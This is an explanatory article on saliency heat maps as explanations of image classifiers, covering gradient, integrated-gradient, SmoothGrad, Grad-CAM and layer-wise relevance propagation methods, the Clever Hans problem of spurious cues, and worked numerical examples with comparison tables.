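# Saliency heat maps as explanations of image classifiers, and the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

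## What a heat map is and what can be asked of it

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories, such as "boat" or "horse". A saliency heat map is a layer of colour over a picture that shows how much of the classifier's result a method of calculation attributes to each part of the picture. Researchers draw these maps because modern classifiers, above all deep neural networks, reach their results through millions of small arithmetical steps that no person can follow. A map gives a quick indication of whether the result came from the object in the picture or from something else in the frame. In the best-known case, researchers used heat maps to discover that a classifier recognised many horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

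### Images, scores and gradients

To a computer, a photograph is an array of numbers. One that is 500 pixels wide and 375 high has 187,500 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue, which makes 562,500 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes those numbers and returns a class score, or logit, for each category. The category with the highest score is its prediction. A final step usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Heat maps are mostly computed from the scores, because the probability of "boat" can rise when the scores for other categories fall, even if the score for "boat" stays the same. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman made this point in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) about their own pictures of what a network had learned.

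Engineers choose the function's general form, and a training procedure then adjusts its internal numbers until the outputs fit the labels that people have attached to a large set of photographs. Simonyan and colleagues trained their 2013 network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A classifier should also work on pictures it wasn't trained on, so developers hold back some labelled photographs and measure the share it classifies correctly, called the test accuracy. Their network ranked the right category first for 60.3% of its held-back images, slightly better than the earlier network it was modelled on.

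If someone brightens a single pixel by a tiny amount and leaves everything else alone, the boat score moves a little, up or down. The gradient is the list of these rates of change, one for every number in the image. In the simplest kind of classifier, a linear one, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so the gradient is just the list of weights and is the same for every photograph. A deep network has no such fixed weights for its pixels, so its gradient describes how the score behaves close to one particular image and can be quite different for another. The parts of an object that matter most can also change between images. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) give the example of ships, where the wheelhouse may count most in one photograph and the sails or the bow in another.

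### From numbers to colours

An attribution method gives each pixel or region of an image a number, called an attribution, for its part in a class score. A heat map shows these numbers as colours, each at its place in the image. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual scheme, in which red marks what raises the score and blue marks what lowers it.

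Each pixel has three colour values and so three attributions, which can be combined in different ways into the single value shown on the map. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value. For methods that divide the score into shares, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) suggests adding the three attributions. A pixel with attributions of +5, −5 and 0 would be bright under the first convention and blank under the second.

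The larger choices are made earlier, in the method itself. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the field and conclude that every method makes assumptions, for instance about the reference image against which it measures a pixel's contribution. They also cite an experiment with six methods and four tasks in which two explanations of the same prediction typically agreed poorly on which features mattered most, with a median rank correlation below 0.5 (1 would mean the same order). Some of this disagreement is less concerning because the methods do not all measure the same thing.

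### Four questions about a bright region

In an invented photograph, a white sailing boat lies at anchor on a lake. Reeds in the foreground hide part of the hull, water fills the lower half of the frame, and the sky above is pale. A classifier gives the photograph a boat score of 10, higher than its score for any other class. Someone computes a heat map and finds a bright patch. The patch might mean at least four things.

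A **sensitivity map**, such as the original saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues, marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. On such a map, the reeds could well be the brightest part of the picture, though they are hardly evidence of a boat. If their pixels shifted a little towards white, more of the hull would seem to show and the boat score would go up. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, make this point with a photograph of a rooster partly behind yellow flowers, where a sensitivity map would pick out the flowers. The map is useful, but it describes how the score would change for slightly different pictures, not what produced the score for this one.

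**Contribution** is the share of the score that the method credits to a region. A method might divide the score of 10 by crediting 7 to the water, 4 to the hull and sail, and −1 to the reeds because they are in the way. Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to show how far contribution can differ from sensitivity. In their example, the capital after ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. An extra dollar adds 10 dollars to the final sum if it goes into the second investment but only 1.05 if it goes into the first, so the second ranks higher on sensitivity. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributed 105,000 dollars and the second only 10,000, so the first ranks higher on contribution, and both rankings are correct.

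In general, no method can provide both in one map. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves this with an argument based on counting. Even a linear classifier, the simplest case, needs *D* + 1 numbers to define it when it has *D* inputs: *D* weights and one constant. A map of the image has only *D* values, so it must leave some information out.

A model **relies** on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes its output. An edit test checks this without a heat map. For example, to test whether a classifier relies on the water in a photo of a boat, one replaces the water with tarmac, leaves the boat as it was, and runs the classifier again. If the boat score drops from 10 to 2, the classifier relied on the water.

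The credit a contribution map gives to a region can differ from the fall in score when that region is removed. The two match for a linear classifier with a suitable replacement, so a credit of 7 for the water predicts a fall of 7 when the water is replaced. But another classifier might return a score of 10 whenever the picture contains a hull, water or both. Painting over either one alone leaves the score at 10, because the other is still there. The score falls only when both are removed, yet a method that has to share out the 10 must still assign it to parts of the picture. Ancona and colleagues suspect something similar in a network that reads handwritten digits, where single pixels in the empty middle of a zero hardly seem to matter but several together do. Reliance can also differ between photographs. If reeds hid the hull completely, the same hull-or-water classifier would depend entirely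 on the water. The result can also depend on whether the water is replaced with tarmac, a grey rectangle or a blurred lake.

Heat maps can also be wrong in practice about what a model relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted artificial signals in training images so they could verify which models depended on them. Attribution methods sometimes highlighted the planted signal even when the model did not rely on it.

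One question is whether a region is **informative** about the label. A feature is informative if it is statistically associated with the label in a collection of photographs. Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of boats, 95 of which show water, and 900 pictures of other things, 18 of which show water. Water is then highly informative about boats. We can establish this by counting, without a classifier, but a classifier trained on the collection may still ignore the water.

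A model can also depend on a feature that carries no information about the label. Suppose a classifier detects boats by their white paint. The brightness it measures at the hull is the paint plus the daylight, so it might measure 50 + 40 = 90 on a bright day and 50 + 10 = 60 at dusk. The sky patch gives the daylight alone, 40 or 10. The classifier subtracts the sky's brightness from the hull's and gets 50 both times. If boats are as common in bright pictures as in dark ones, the sky's brightness does not indicate whether a boat is present, but editing only the sky will still change the classifier's score.

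Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) name lighting and weather as likely suppressors in photographs and list many popular attribution methods that give suppressors a non-zero score. A map that highlighted a bright sky would then be accurate about the model, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model treats the sky as a sign of boats.

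### Clever Hans

Someone who has to trust a classifier most needs to know what it relies on, and the standard warning about reliance is the case of a horse named Hans. In Berlin in 1904, a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, was showing the public how Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. Hans also seemed to read, spell and know the calendar. He answered strangers when his master was away, which made simple fraud hard to believe, and that September a commission of thirteen men reported that it had found no tricks. The psychologist Carl Stumpf began a closer investigation in October. His co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments and reported the results in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911).

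The decisive test was to ask Hans questions whose answers nobody present knew. When he was shown a card with a number on it, Hans tapped correctly in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials if the questioner did not. In tests with large blinders, 89% of his answers were right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. So Hans needed to see a person who knew the answer. Pfungst eventually worked out that people bent forward very slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and jerked their heads up very slightly at the right count, without realizing they did either. He then made the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20.

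In machine learning, the counterpart of the head movement is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the collected data but has no proper connection with it. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give the example of a highway behind the cars in pictures. A Clever Hans predictor is a model that scores well on its test because it uses a spurious cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers seldom define the term "Clever Hans" formally, and treats it as another name for reliance on a "shortcut". Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a classifier that recognised boats by the water and trains by the rails. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*,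 report that the problem persists even in foundation models, the very large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses.

People decide which cues count as "proper". A classifier that finds boats by finding lakes may suit someone who sorts holiday pictures, but it won't suit a boatyard that keeps its stock on trailers. A heat map can show, at best, whether the classifier depends on the water. It can't show whether the water is a spurious cue, because the pixels are the same for both users.

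### Why test accuracy misses a shared cue

Hans passed his public tests because the people asking the questions knew the answers, so the cue was present in each test. Test photographs also contain the cue a classifier learned in training when they come from the same pool as the training photographs, as they usually do.

If the test set is the earlier 1,000 photographs with 100 boats, a classifier that answers "boat" when, and only when, there is water gets 95 of the boats and 882 of the other 900 pictures right, for a test accuracy of 97.7%. A classifier that recognises hulls and sails would have the same accuracy if it missed five boats and raised 18 false alarms. A larger test set from the same pool would only measure that accuracy more precisely. At the boatyard, however, the water classifier will miss every boat on dry land.

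Scoring the five boats without water separately gets more out of the test set, because the water classifier gets all five wrong. But this works only for someone who already suspects that the classifier relies on water and has sorted the pictures accordingly, and it would be impossible if every boat in the collection were afloat.

Someone with a classifier, a high test accuracy and a set of photographs still has to work out what the classifier relies on, using a heat map and whatever other evidence is needed. The map's main attraction is that it can draw attention to a feature nobody had thought of. However, Bender and colleagues note that attribution methods cannot highlight the absence of a feature. If a classifier answers "boat" partly because there is no road in the picture, the map has no road pixels to colour. They add that these methods can also miss a dependence on the scale of an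 object or on the colour profile of the whole image.

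## Computing a map from gradients

Computing a heat map takes the least work with gradient methods, because the software that trains neural networks already calculates gradients. A function with two inputs can show how these methods differ. Let the boat score be *f* = min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ is the amount of hull that a detector finds in a photograph and x₂ is the amount of water, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is the sum of the two inputs, capped at 1. In a photograph with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.6, the inputs add up to 1.5, so the score is 1.

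### The plain gradient

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed using the gradient of a classifier's probability to explain a single decision. In one example, a classifier separated handwritten twos from eights. For a two, the gradient highlighted the blank areas where an eight would have additional strokes.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a deep network and used the class score in place of the probability. Close to a given image I₀, the score for class *c* is approximately linear:

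S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The gradient map shows the numbers in w as colours. To compute them, the software first runs the image forward through the network to get the score of the chosen class. It then applies the chain rule in a single backward pass to find the rate of change of that score with respect to every pixel.

Simonyan and colleagues also used their maps to draw boxes around objects, and entered the boxes in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4% with five guesses per image. The winner's was 29.9%, but it had learned from marked object locations and their network had not. So gradient maps tend to fall on or near the object. But a map scores well on this kind of test by covering the object, so one that correctly showed a boat classifier's reliance on water would score badly.

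In the two-input example, the gradient is (0, 0) because the inputs add up to well over 1 and a slight change in either has no effect on the score. The gradient describes sensitivity correctly, but it assigns no credit to the hull or the water, even though the score came entirely from them. This flattening is usually called saturation. Baehrens and colleagues acknowledged that their method gives no meaningful explanation where the probability is flat.

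Real networks saturate too. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) faded photographs in from black and recorded a large image classifier's output. The output for the correct class rose while the picture was still dim and had almost stopped changing by full brightness.

### Gradient times input

A gradient also does not account for how much of a feature is present. Multiplying each rate of change by the value of its input, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, includes that amount. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate is exact for a linear function, such as the investment example above. For many networks, the product also equals the result of the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes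 the score backwards through the layers.

Gradient times input gives (0, 0) at (0.9, 0.6) because the gradient is still zero there. If the photograph had contained less hull and water, say (0.3, 0.2), the score would have been 0.5, and the method would have correctly divided it into 0.3 and 0.2.

The product of gradient and input can also give an input far too much credit. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider a unit that outputs 0 until its input passes 10 and then outputs the excess. At an input of 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the gradient has jumped from 0 to 1, so the input gets a credit of 10.1. The balancing −10 goes to a constant inside the unit, which a heat map doesn't show.

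Multiplying the gradient by the input produces a map that looks sharper than the gradient alone, but the sharpness may come from the photograph. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get around saturation by averaging the gradient over a series of images. The user chooses a baseline x′, often a black picture, and the method follows a straight line from it to the photograph x:

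IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice the computer replaces the integral with a sum:

1. Blend the baseline and the photograph in many small steps, from all baseline to all photograph.
2. Compute the gradient at each blend and take the average.
3. Multiply each pixel's average by the difference between its values in the photograph and in the baseline.

With a baseline of (0, 0), the blends in the example are (0.9α, 0.6α), which add up to 1.5α. The gradient is (1, 1) until α reaches two thirds and (0, 0) afterwards, so it averages two thirds for each input. Multiplying by 0.9 and 0.6 gives (0.6, 0.4).

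These two numbers add up to 1, which is the score at the photograph minus the score at the baseline. Integrated gradients always add up to this difference, a property called completeness. On each small step along the line, the score changes by each input's gradient times its movement, summed over all inputs, so the steps together add up to the whole change. Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the difference in scores, and they advise using more steps if it is further off.

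The table compares the results with what happens when someone sets one input to zero and runs the function again.

| Calculation at (0.9, 0.6) | Hull, x₁ | Water, x₂ | What the numbers mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Rate at which the score changes for a slight change in the input |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | Straight-line estimate of the fall in score if the input were zero |
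| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.6 | 0.4 | Share of the rise from the baseline's score, with both inputs growing in proportion |
| Removing one input at a time | 0.4 | 0.1 | Actual fall in score if that input alone were zero |

All four calculations are correct, but gradient times input is a poor estimate of the actual falls, and so are integrated gradients. They give the hull 0.6, but removing it would lower the score by only 0.4, because the water would make up for part of the loss. The falls from removal, 0.4 and 0.1, leave half the score unexplained. At (1, 1), neither removal would lower the score, as with the hull-or-water classifier above. Shrikumar and colleagues used this case in 2017 to show that removal can fail for the same reason as the gradient.

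Completeness fixes the sum of the credits but allows different ways of dividing it. If the path first raised the hull to 0.9 and then the water to 0.6, the hull would receive 0.9 of the credit and the water 0.1. In the opposite order, the hull would receive 0.4 and the water 0.6. Averaging the two orders gives 0.65 and 0.35, which is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. All three divisions add up to 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* concedes that choosing between the Shapley value and integrated gradients is somewhat subjective.

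The argument for the straight path is that it treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths keep the method's other main properties but may lose this symmetry. The original paper also claimed that integrated gradients were unique in certain respects. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to those claims, but that other sets of axioms do uniquely characterize the method. The mathematical case for integrated gradients is therefore only as strong as the case for the axioms, and a user may have no reason to require them.

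For some classifiers, the extra computation that integrated gradients require makes little difference. *Seeing Why* (Tongloy and Jomtarak, 2026) studies quantum and optical classifiers whose scores are quadratic in the encoded image when one normalising factor is held fixed. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline are then exactly half of gradient times input, so both methods rank the pixels in the same order. For example, if the score is the product of two inputs, 2 × 3 = 6, gradient times input assigns 6 to each input, which adds up to twice the score. Integrated gradients assign 3 to each, which adds up to the score.

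### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of ordinary networks are speckled, with bright pixels scattered far from anything recognisable, and maps made with integrated gradients still have some of this speckle. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) attribute part of it to the straight path, which brings in all the pixels at the same rate. Their path brings in the least important pixels first, and for a picture of a flower pot it left less noise outside the pot.

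Smilkov and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradient itself. They shifted an image so slightly that nobody could see the difference, and the network classified it correctly all the way. Yet the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. If gradients fluctuate this much between images that look identical, an average over the neighbourhood should be more informative than the value at one point. SmoothGrad computes that average:

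M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

M is the gradient map, and the sum runs over *n* copies of the image, each with new random noise added to every pixel. Smilkov and colleagues got the best maps with noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. The same averaging also works with integrated gradients.

The SmoothGrad paper reports that, across 200 random images, its maps were consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients. The comparison was made by eye because no correct map was known. The paper also acknowledges that the speckle might be real, since the network might depend on scattered pixels. In that case, SmoothGrad would remove accurate information and leave a more convincing picture.

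Smoothing does not fix saturation. With 15% noise in the two-input example, only about one noisy copy in a hundred falls below the ceiling, so SmoothGrad gives roughly (0.01, 0.01). The values are equal because the two slopes are equal, regardless of how much hull or water there is.

The added noise can also push pixel values out of range. For example, half of the noisy copies make a pure white pixel brighter than white, which is impossible in a real photograph. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to these out-of-range values and estimates their contribution at up to 12.6% in one experiment.

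### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM for convolutional networks. It avoids pixel-level speckle by stopping the gradient calculation before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly a pattern occurs at each place. In the last convolutional layer, the patterns can be as complex as parts of objects, and the grid still shows roughly where they are.

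The method first gives each feature map Aₖ a weight, the average over its Z cells of the gradient of the class score *y*:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps, replaces negative totals with zero and stretches the result to the size of the photograph:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose the last layer had two feature maps, one for sails with a weight of 0.5 and one for reeds with a weight of −0.2. A cell with a sail value of 8 and a reed value of 0 would get 4. A cell with a sail value of 0 and a reed value of 10 would get −2, which becomes 0, so the finished map would not show that the reeds counted against "boat".

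In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid is 14 by 14. When the grid is stretched over a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, each of its 196 values covers almost a thousand pixels. The smooth outline of a Grad-CAM blob comes from this stretching and doesn't show the exact shape the network responded to. A small tag in the corner of a picture might fill only one or two cells. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the blob by a map from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method.

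Grad-CAM's main advantage is that it distinguishes between classes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, its map for the cat class marked the cat and its map for the dog class marked the dog, whereas the fine-grained methods it was compared with produced nearly identical maps for both classes. In a test of locating objects with boxes, Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for gradient maps of the same network.

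The weights can be misleading, though, because if a pattern counts for the class in one part of the picture and against it in another, the gradients can cancel in the average and leave the feature map with almost no weight. Saturation can also affect Grad-CAM. If x₁ and x₂ were the averages of two feature maps and the network applied min(1, x₁ + x₂) to them, both weights would be zero at (0.9, 0.6) and the heat map would be blank.

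### Choices that change the picture

Two people can apply the same method to the same network and photograph and get different maps, because each person chooses several settings.

A gradient map can be computed from a class's score or from its probability. When a classifier is confident, the probability barely changes with the score. If "boat" leads the only other class by 10 points, its probability changes at a rate of only 0.00005 per point of score. Credit computed from the probability also depends on what else is in the picture. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues (2016), an input of 100 gets a credit of 0.5 on its own but 0.25 when a second input of 100 is present. Credit computed from the score is 100 both times. However, an input that raises every class's score equally also gets credit this way, even though it doesn't affect the decision. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting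 an input's average weight over all the classes.

A user can compute a map for any class, including one the network did not predict. If a network misclassifies a boat as a seaplane, the "boat" and "seaplane" maps may both highlight the water. Smilkov and colleagues scale two such maps to the same range, subtract one from the other, and show one class in red and the other in blue.

**Baseline.** Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, so a black baseline gives black pixels zero credit. Sturmfels and colleagues show a killer whale whose black parts are missing from the map for this reason. A white baseline would likewise give zero credit to the white hull of the boat on the lake. In the two-input example, a baseline of (0.9, 0) gives credits of (0, 0.1). The hull gets no credit because it is already in the baseline,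 and the 0.1 is what the water adds when the hull is already at 0.9.

Other baselines also have faults. A blurred copy of the photograph hardly differs from the original in smooth areas such as sky, so the map emphasises fine detail. Setting every pixel as far as possible from its real value avoids a blind colour, but the resulting image still contains a great deal of information about the photograph. Random noise matches some pixels by chance. Averaging over many random baselines corrects this, but the user still has to choose the kind of noise. The meaning of a zero input also depends on the software. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from their pictures, so an input of zeros to their network represented that average image, not a black one.

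Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no visible content. A low score alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until it scored zero for "elephant", and traces of the altered image might then appear in the map. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) advise users to decide what they want to measure differences against. This seems the best rule, although it means that no baseline is right for every purpose.

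**Signs and colour channels.** Signed values are useful when the sign means the same thing throughout a collection, as with digits that are always white on black, but in ordinary photographs it often doesn't. Smilkov and colleagues explain that a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one, so they got clearer pictures by using absolute values. However, absolute values can also hide a finding. In a network that graded eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative credit inside the lesions and positive credit around their edges, and concluded that the network focused on the boundary. Absolute values would have hidden this difference by making both areas bright. The map also depends on how the three colour values are combined, as in the earlier example of a pixel with +5 and −5.

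A few pixels usually have far higher values than the rest, so the map may be almost entirely black if the brightest colour stands for the highest value. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile. In a photograph of 187,500 pixels, this gives the top 1,875 the same colour, even if one has twenty times the value of another. Software that rescales each map separately can make a very weak map look as bright as a strong one, so brightness can be compared between photographs only if their maps share a scale.

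### Training networks for steadier maps

The choices so far leave the network unchanged, but some researchers train networks to have gradients that are easier to read, usually by adversarial training. For each training picture, the computer looks for the change that most increases the network's error without altering any pixel by more than a small limit ε, then trains the network on the changed picture. The resulting maps are sparser, with high values on fewer pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this to a hidden penalty. When ε is small, the worst change raises the error by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Training on the changed pictures keeps that sum down, and a penalty of this form is known to push many values to zero.

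In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked whether such maps are also stable. For a single-layer network, they proved that the gradient map can change only slowly if the score function has little curvature. To reduce curvature in deeper networks, they added a block that blurs the feature maps near the start of the network and adds the result back to the originals. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the blurring block on three collections: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNette (ten classes from the larger ImageNet). Instability in the table is the change in a gradient map relative to the change in the network's scores, so lower is better.

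| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Instability, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Instability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Instability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable when random noise was added to the picture, and blurring made them more stable still. On the measure in the table, however, adversarial training made the maps less stable, and blurring recovered only part of the loss. By that measure, ordinary training gave the most stable maps on all three collections. Its classifiers were also far more accurate, by almost 30 percentage points on ImageNette.

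Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated on a five-point scale whether they agreed that a map gave enough information to understand the decision. Their average agreement was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with blurring. Their average trust in the classification was 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. The pictures came from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the networks with the more trusted maps were about ten points less accurate, so the ratings are evidence of how the maps look to people, not of how far to trust the classifier.

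Retraining also produces a different network, which may rely on different features. It can help someone who is still building a classifier and will accept the loss of accuracy, but a clean map of the retrained network does not show what the original network relied on.

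## Computing a map by passing scores back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) leaves the trained network unchanged and replaces the gradient calculation with a different backward pass. Researchers used it to discover that a horse classifier relied on a copyright tag. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP as a way to divide a class score among the pixels. LRP starts with the score at the top of the network and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, and so on down to the pixels. Each unit's or pixel's share is called its relevance. An LRP map needs only one forward pass and one backward pass, so it takes about as much computation as a gradient map.

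### Conservation and the basic rule

A unit in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In the formulas below, aᵢ is the output of unit *i*, wᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to unit *j* in the next layer up, and zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ is what *i* contributes to *j*'s total.

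Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a requirement. The relevance in every layer has to add up to the class score:

f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = Σₚ Rₚ

Here *j* runs over one layer, *i* over the layer below it and *p* over the pixels. This conservation rule resembles the completeness property of integrated gradients, but the relevances add up to the score itself rather than to the difference between that score and a baseline's.

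Conservation alone leaves almost everything open. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that a map can satisfy it by spreading the score evenly over all the pixels, or by giving the whole score to the first pixel. LRP therefore also needs a rule for dividing each unit's relevance. The basic rule divides it in proportion to the contributions:

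Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

A network with two inputs, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 2, and no biases shows how this works:

h₁ = ReLU(a₁ + a₂) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(2a₁ − 0.5a₂) = 1

f = h₁ + 2h₂ = 5

1. The score of 5 consists of 3 from h₁ and 2 from h₂, so these are their relevances.
2. The total of h₁ consists of 1 from a₁ and 2 from a₂, so its relevance of 3 splits into 1 and 2.
3. The total of h₂ consists of 2 from a₁ and −1 from a₂. Its relevance of 2 splits in the same proportion, into 4 and −2.
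4. Altogether, a₁ receives 1 + 4 = 5 and a₂ receives 2 − 2 = 0.

The map is (5, 0), and its entries add up to the score. Gradient times input also gives (5, 0), because the score rises by 5 per unit of a₁ and does not change with a₂.

Most networks have biases, and the user has to choose how to treat them. Bach and colleagues include the bias among the contributions in the denominator, so it absorbs some relevance and the pixels' relevances no longer add up exactly to the score. The formula above leaves the bias out, so the inputs share all the relevance. This choice can determine whether a saturated classifier's map is blank. A network could compute the earlier boat score, min(1, x₁ + x₂), as ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With 0.9 of hull and 0.6 of water, that is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The basic rule then gives (0, 0), like the gradient, if the denominator includes the bias of −1, and (0.6,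 0.4), like integrated gradients, if it doesn't.

Another network could use the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) to compute the same boat score. In that network the ReLU returns 0 and the whole score comes from a constant, so neither input receives any of the score. Two classifiers that give the same score for every input can therefore have different LRP maps, which cannot happen with gradients or integrated gradients.

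A pixel with the value 0 contributes nothing to any total, so the basic rule gives it no relevance. In one experiment with handwritten digits, Bach and colleagues coded white pixels as −1 and black pixels as 1. For a "4", the map gave strong positive relevance to the blank space at the top, where a "9" would have a closing stroke. If white had been coded as 0, the map would have given that space no relevance. LRP doesn't require a baseline image, but the choice of pixel values has a similar effect.

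### Other rules, other maps

The basic rule becomes unstable when a unit's contributions nearly cancel. If h₂ received 2 and −1.99, its total would be 0.01, and its relevance of 2 would split into 400 and −398. The ε-rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / (Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + ε · sign(Σᵢ zᵢⱼ))) Rⱼ

Adding ε makes some relevance disappear at every step. With ε = 1, the small network's map is (2.29, 0.42), which adds up to only 2.71. Units with small totals lose the largest share, so h₁ passes on three quarters of its relevance and h₂ only half. Bach and colleagues found that ε = 0.01 gave the finest detail and the most negative relevance in photographs, while larger values gave coarser and more positive maps. They suggest that many small totals come from positive and negative contributions that almost cancel, so damping these units removes much of the negative relevance.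 They checked this explanation on only a few images.

The αβ-rule treats positive contributions, z⁺, and negative ones, z⁻, separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

The sign of β varies between papers. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016), use the form above with α = 2 and β = 1. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign before β and require α + β = 1, so their α = 2 and β = −1 mean the same thing. With these values, a unit passes twice its own relevance to its positive inputs and minus its own relevance to its negative inputs, so the total equals what it received. A unit with no negative inputs needs an exception, because it would otherwise pass on twice what it received.

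With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. All of h₂'s relevance then goes to a₁, because a₂ only lowered h₂, and the map becomes (3, 2). *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that this rule is the same as another method, Excitation Backprop.

Several recent papers use the γ-rule, which multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before distributing the relevance. It equals the basic rule when γ = 0 and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows.

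| Calculation for the small network | a₁ | a₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 2.29 | 0.42 | 2.71 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Actual fall in score if that input alone were zero | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The network, the input and the score are the same in every row. The input a₂ adds 2 to the score through h₁ and subtracts 2 through h₂. The basic rule counts both effects, which cancel, while the positive-only rule counts only the addition. If a₂ stood for the water under a boat, the basic rule would assign the water none of the score and the positive-only rule would assign it two fifths. A reader who doesn't know which rule produced a map can't tell what a bright region means, so the rule is part of the explanation. Neither map predicts both falls in the last row.

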